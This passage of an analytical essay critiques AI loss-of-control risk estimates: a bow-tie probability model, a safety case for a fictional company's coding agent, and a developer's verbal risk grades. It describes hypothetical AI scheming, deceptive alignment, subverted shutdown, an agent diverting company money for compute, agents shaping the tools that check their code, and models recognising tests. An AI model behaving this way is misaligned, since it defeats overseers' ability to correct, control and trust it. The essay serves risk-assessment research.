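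One of the threats is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well until it has a chance to pursue other aims. Three barriers are meant to stop it: training the AI to accept correction, inspecting and monitoring it, and "scalable alignment techniques", which should keep working as AI becomes more capable. In the preprint, the threat has a probability of 0.20 and the barriers have failure probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, so this path contributes 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 0.027, the largest of the six contributions. The last column of the table, which is not in the preprint, shows the result if the barriers on each path fail together as often as their probabilities allow.

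| Threat | Probability | Barrier failure probabilities | Contribution | Contribution if barriers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.0162 | 0.060 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.0198 | 0.072 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.0270 | 0.090 |
| Lock-in of the wrong values | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.0149 | 0.054 |
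| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.0218 | 0.056 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.0248 | 0.045 |
| Total | 0.89 | | 0.124 | 0.377 |

The paper also gives each input a range. For deceptive alignment, the range is 0.15 to 0.30, with 0.20 as the most likely value. The paper calculates the total 1,000 times, each time with random values drawn from all the ranges. The median was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is a little higher than the 12.4% in the table because the ranges for four of the threats extend further above the most likely value than below it.

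### Where the inputs came from

The paper cites Hubinger and colleagues (2019) for the 0.20 and says they put deceptive alignment at about 20% to 40% *conditional on misalignment*. But it uses 0.20 as an unconditional probability. If the chance of misalignment is 0.4, a conditional probability of 0.20 gives an unconditional probability of 0.08, and the path contributes 0.011 instead of 0.027. The paper also mentions tests in which deception occurred 20% to 30% of the time. That is a rate of behavior, which could just as easily come from systems that all deceive occasionally as from a minority disposed to deceive.

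The left half of the bow-tie has 23 inputs. The paper marks 12 of them as inferred from more general statements, with no direct quotation for the value or range, and four others as at least partly inferred. For example, the 0.60 for correction training is inferred from Carlsmith's 40% credence that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Carlsmith's figure is about the difficulty of a research problem, not how often one training method would fail against a deceptive AI.

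The same 40% appears in the notes for five inputs, three of them on the deceptive alignment path. Anyone who became more optimistic about alignment would have to lower all five, so these inputs are not independent.

Some of the inputs also rest on estimates of the final outcome. To support its 0.45 for scalable alignment techniques, the paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a survey in which the median expert gave 10%. It then compares its result with estimates from Ord, Carlsmith and the same survey, and reports that they agree. This is weak confirmation, because the model is likely to agree with sources that helped set its inputs.

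The paper assigns correction training a high failure probability because a deceptive AI has an incentive to subvert it. In this respect the paper is more careful than many analyses, because the figure is at least an attempt to estimate how the barrier performs against a misaligned system.

### A barrier that may already have failed

It is odd to list scalable alignment techniques as a barrier against deceptive alignment. If developers have used these techniques and the AI is only pretending to be aligned, the techniques have already failed.

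The authors could reply that 0.20 is the probability before any barrier acts. The figure would then describe an AI that nobody had tried to align, and the techniques would be one way to prevent the deception. But the tests they cite to support this figure would also have to involve such an AI, and developers normally give their models some alignment training before anyone tests them for deception.

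If the 0.20 instead describes an AI after alignment training, the third barrier should have a failure probability of 1. The path then contributes 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.06, and the total rises from 12.4% to 15.7%, which is above the top of the reported interval even though the 0.20 is unchanged. Training the AI to accept correction raises the same problem because it is also a kind of alignment training.

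### Threats that exclude each other

Adding up the six paths is correct only if no two of them can lead to a loss of control together. The paper therefore treats the threats as mutually exclusive, with negligible overlap. This is hard to believe, since a deceptive AI might well also seek power and resist being shut down.

The ranges also conflict with this assumption, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot exceed 1 in total, and the upper ends of the six threat ranges sum to 1.28. In one test of their model, the authors set all six threats to these upper values and report a total of 17.9%.

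The error has little effect on the total. If the six paths were independent instead of exclusive, the chance that at least one led to a loss of control would be 11.8%.

### Barriers that fail together

The assumption that barriers fail independently has a much larger effect. Several barriers cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. On the deceptive alignment path, the most reliable barrier has a failure probability of 0.45. If the other two always fail when it does, the path contributes 0.20 × 0.45, or 0.09, more than three times the original figure. Making the same assumption for every path gives a total of 37.7%, with all the paper's inputs unchanged.

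At the other extreme, the barriers on a path might never all fail at once. This is consistent with the inputs on all six paths, and would make the total zero. So the inputs alone show only that the total is between 0 and 37.7%. To get 12.4%, the paper adds an assumption about dependence, for which it gives no evidence.

The barriers plausibly have some tendency to fail together, though neither extreme is plausible. An AI that can fool the people monitoring it may also be able to fool the people who train it to accept correction. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 8% chance that the barriers on every path fail together, and otherwise treats them as independent. The total would be 0.92 × 12.4% + 0.08 × 37.7%, or about 14.5%, just above the reported interval.

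The paper concludes that its model is most sensitive to how likely the threats are. Moving all six threat probabilities to the ends of their ranges changed the total to 8.2% or 17.9%, while doing the same for scalable alignment techniques changed it only to 11.5% or 14.1%. But the analysis never varied the dependence between barriers, which could have changed the total more than any input it did vary.

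### Why the interval is so narrow

The reported interval is only 3.1 percentage points wide, although the inputs are mostly guesses. It is this narrow largely because every input is drawn independently. In any one round some inputs come out high and others low, and the differences mostly cancel. The paper instead calls the narrow interval a sign of consistency and robustness "under the given assumptions".

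If all the inputs rose and fell together, as they might if they depended on one view of how hard alignment is, the 90% interval would run from 6.4% to 23.5%. It would be more than five times as wide, even though the range of each input would not change.

Drawing repeated barriers independently contributes to the problem. Scalable alignment techniques appear on three paths, as do limits on computing power and model size. Monitoring and international governance appear on two each. Each appearance is a separate input with its own random draw, so in a single round the same alignment techniques might fail 38% of the time on one path and 52% on another. Drawing one value for each repeated barrier would widen the interval by about a fifth. Even when every draw is independent, the published ranges imply an interval about 3.8 points wide, so the reported one is somewhat too narrow.

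The paper models no correlation between barriers and acknowledges that it may therefore underestimate correlated failures. The slightly longer upper tail of its results comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from the lopsided ranges for the threats. The paper suggests that this tail reflects the possibility of correlated failures, but it can't, because the simulation contains none.

The most misleading figure on the right side of the bow-tie is an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper presents this as the severity given that humans have lost control, and infers that measures to limit the damage work in most scenarios. But the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the result is about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds up the severities of several consequences that can occur together. The 1.85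 is low mainly because loss of control is fairly unlikely in the model, so it is not evidence that the mitigation would work.

### A safety case for a fictional company

The second attempt comes from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. (This is Stephen Barrett, not the Barrett who helped build ASI-PATH.) They wanted to know whether decision-makers understand the safety arguments they rely on, and tried out their method on an invented company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

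The safety case begins with the claim that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. Barrett and colleagues then divide the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes:

```
Unacceptable harm from the coding agent     below 1 in 10,000
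├─ With human malice                        below 1 in 20,000
└─ Without human malice                     below 1 in 20,000
   ├─ Through mistakes                      below 1 in 40,000
   └─ Through scheming                      below 1 in 40,000
      ├─ In the robots' software            below 1 in 40,000
      └─ In RobotCorp's own systems         no figure
```

They define scheming as intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with RobotCorp's intentions. The figure "below 1 in 40,000" is a budget, though anyone who saw it outside the paper might take it for a finding that scheming is rare. It comes from halving the target for harm without malice, not from anything known about the agent. Barrett and colleagues list the missing derivation of the 1 in 10,000 figure among the open objections to their own case. In a trial of their method, a team member playing the decision-maker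 recorded understanding the derivation "not at all", although the decision depended on it.

The budget does not quite add up either. Harm through the robots' software may use the full 1 in 40,000 allowed for scheming, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks RobotCorp's own systems, for example by diverting company money to buy computing power. Barrett and colleagues say they have not yet set the shares for these two routes.

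As in the bow-tie model, the branches can be added only if they do not overlap. To prevent overlap, Barrett and colleagues assign a harm with several causes to the branch of the dominant cause, but they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. They note that guidance on human insiders made them think of two cases the scheming branch does not cover, an AI that manipulates an employee and an AI that helps an outside attacker.

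### Assuming that the agent is misaligned

In the safety case, Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent has a misaligned goal, rather than giving this a probability, and ask whether safeguards would prevent the harm. In a fault tree, the misaligned goal would be a house event set to true. This assumption makes the requirement on the safeguards stricter. If RobotCorp could justify a credence of 0.1 in a misaligned goal, safeguards that let harm through once in 4,000 would meet the limit. With the goal assumed, they must let it through no more than once in 40,000.

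There are three sets of arguments for the product code. The first is that the agent lacks the ability to scheme. It comes from a Google DeepMind safety case, and Barrett and colleagues expect to drop it because the evidence for it is weak. The second relies on physical limits on the robot that software cannot override. The third relies on checks that catch harmful code before it enters the product. Barrett and colleagues want these checks to work against an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes.

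They do not calculate how good the checks have to be, but this can be worked out from the budget. Suppose the agent attempts one harmful change in the three months, and the physical limits fail to contain such a change one time in 100. The checks must then miss no more than one harmful change in 400. To show this with 99% confidence, testers would have to plant about 1,840 harmful changes and see the checks catch every one. If the agent makes 100 independent attempts, the checks must miss no more than about one in 40,000, and the test would need about 184,000 planted changes. The planted changes would also have to resemble those a real schemer would make.

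Barrett and colleagues list the evidence they would want, with each item entered in the safety case as "to be gathered". Testers would plant attacks spread over two to five changes. A red team would learn which of its attempts had failed and try again. Two groups of reviewers would look for faults in the agent's code, with only one group seeing the agent's explanation of it, so that RobotCorp could compare their results.

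They also plan to measure whether different checking tools miss the same defects, and they count a shared weakness among the serious open objections to the case. They worry in particular that an agent might help write the tools that check its code, which could give all the tools the same blind spots. The bow-tie model simply treats such failures as independent.

Too much was missing for RobotCorp to use the case to approve the agent, so Barrett and colleagues changed the decision it was meant to support. The head of product development only has to decide whether to pay for more work on the safeguards and the evidence, and a decision on deployment would come later. An unproven limit is acceptable for this purpose because the question is whether the team could plausibly meet it.

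### Risk grades in words

Developers of the most capable models usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low" but gives no probability in that summary.

In February, Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's July grade for that model as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. The risk could evidently rise more than once while the grade stayed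 "very low", and readers could not tell by how much.

Anthropic raised its risk grade in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company now considered the risk "low rather than very low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. Greater uncertainty often justifies a higher grade because it can raise the average probability. Suppose an analyst was sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 and now gives equal credence to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, five times the earlier figure. A one-word grade doesn't show whether the risk seems higher or the analyst is just less sure.

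This also helps explain why the grade stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on its automated alignment test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports the company's concern that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make a good score weaker evidence of alignment.

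Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the argument behind the August grade. Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from misalignment it may have missed, and misalignment that appears only in some contexts from pervasive misalignment. It judges separately how likely each kind is and how likely safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe if it is present. This is close to a variable with several states, each with its own failure rates for the safeguards, but Anthropic uses words instead of numerical probabilities.

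It is hard to check how these verbal estimates combine. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and its assessment of their alignment. Alone, two of these grounds each make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that, starting from even odds, an "unlikely" ground lowers the probability to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one lowers it to 35%. If the four grounds are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all rely on the same evidence, they lower it no further than 20%. "Very unlikely" could reasonably describe 2%, but hardly 20%.

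Anthropic also judges that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from this kind of misalignment. If that means 60%, the remaining risk is about 0.7% in the first case and 8% in the second. These percentages are invented, and Anthropic might choose very different ones. But without percentages, a reader cannot tell how much the conclusion depends on the four grounds being independent.

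Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later reviewed the report for METR, an outside evaluation organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk is low.

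### Acting on an estimate, a limit or a word

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs some estimate of the risk, and the bow-tie model provides one. The paper notes that one in eight is far above the one in a million that US and Canadian government departments usually treat as negligible. Most of the errors in the model don't change this conclusion, since 12%, 16% and 38% are all far above one in a million. They matter much more to someone who wants to choose between barriers or to know whether the risk has fallen by a percentage point. The paper includes the model's inputs, so readers can find the errors and recalculate the total.

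A limit is more useful to engineers. From RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000, the team can work out the required catch rate and then how many changes to plant in a test, which the team can fail. But the limit doesn't help a government that wants to know how likely scheming is. It could also do harm if someone quoted it without explaining that nobody has shown the agent meets it.

Grading risk in words avoids false precision, and a change of grade is a useful warning when the same developer uses the same scale. But a grade of "low" would be of little use to RobotCorp, because Anthropic's grade covers catastrophic harm and RobotCorp has to consider a single death or a loss of $10 million. Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem with the Google DeepMind safety case. It concerned severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion, and it relied on oversight inside Google that a customer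 would not have. They recommend that developers give customers safety arguments for the model as a component, including the conditions under which the arguments hold and the ways the model is known to fail.

People who agree on a grade may still disagree about what should follow from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, not misalignment. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For someone deciding whether to take precautions, whether the models have crossed that threshold may matter more than the grade.

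Developers could keep the words and attach a range of odds to each, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with their nine likelihood bands. A regulator would then know whether moving from "very low" to "low" meant the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.
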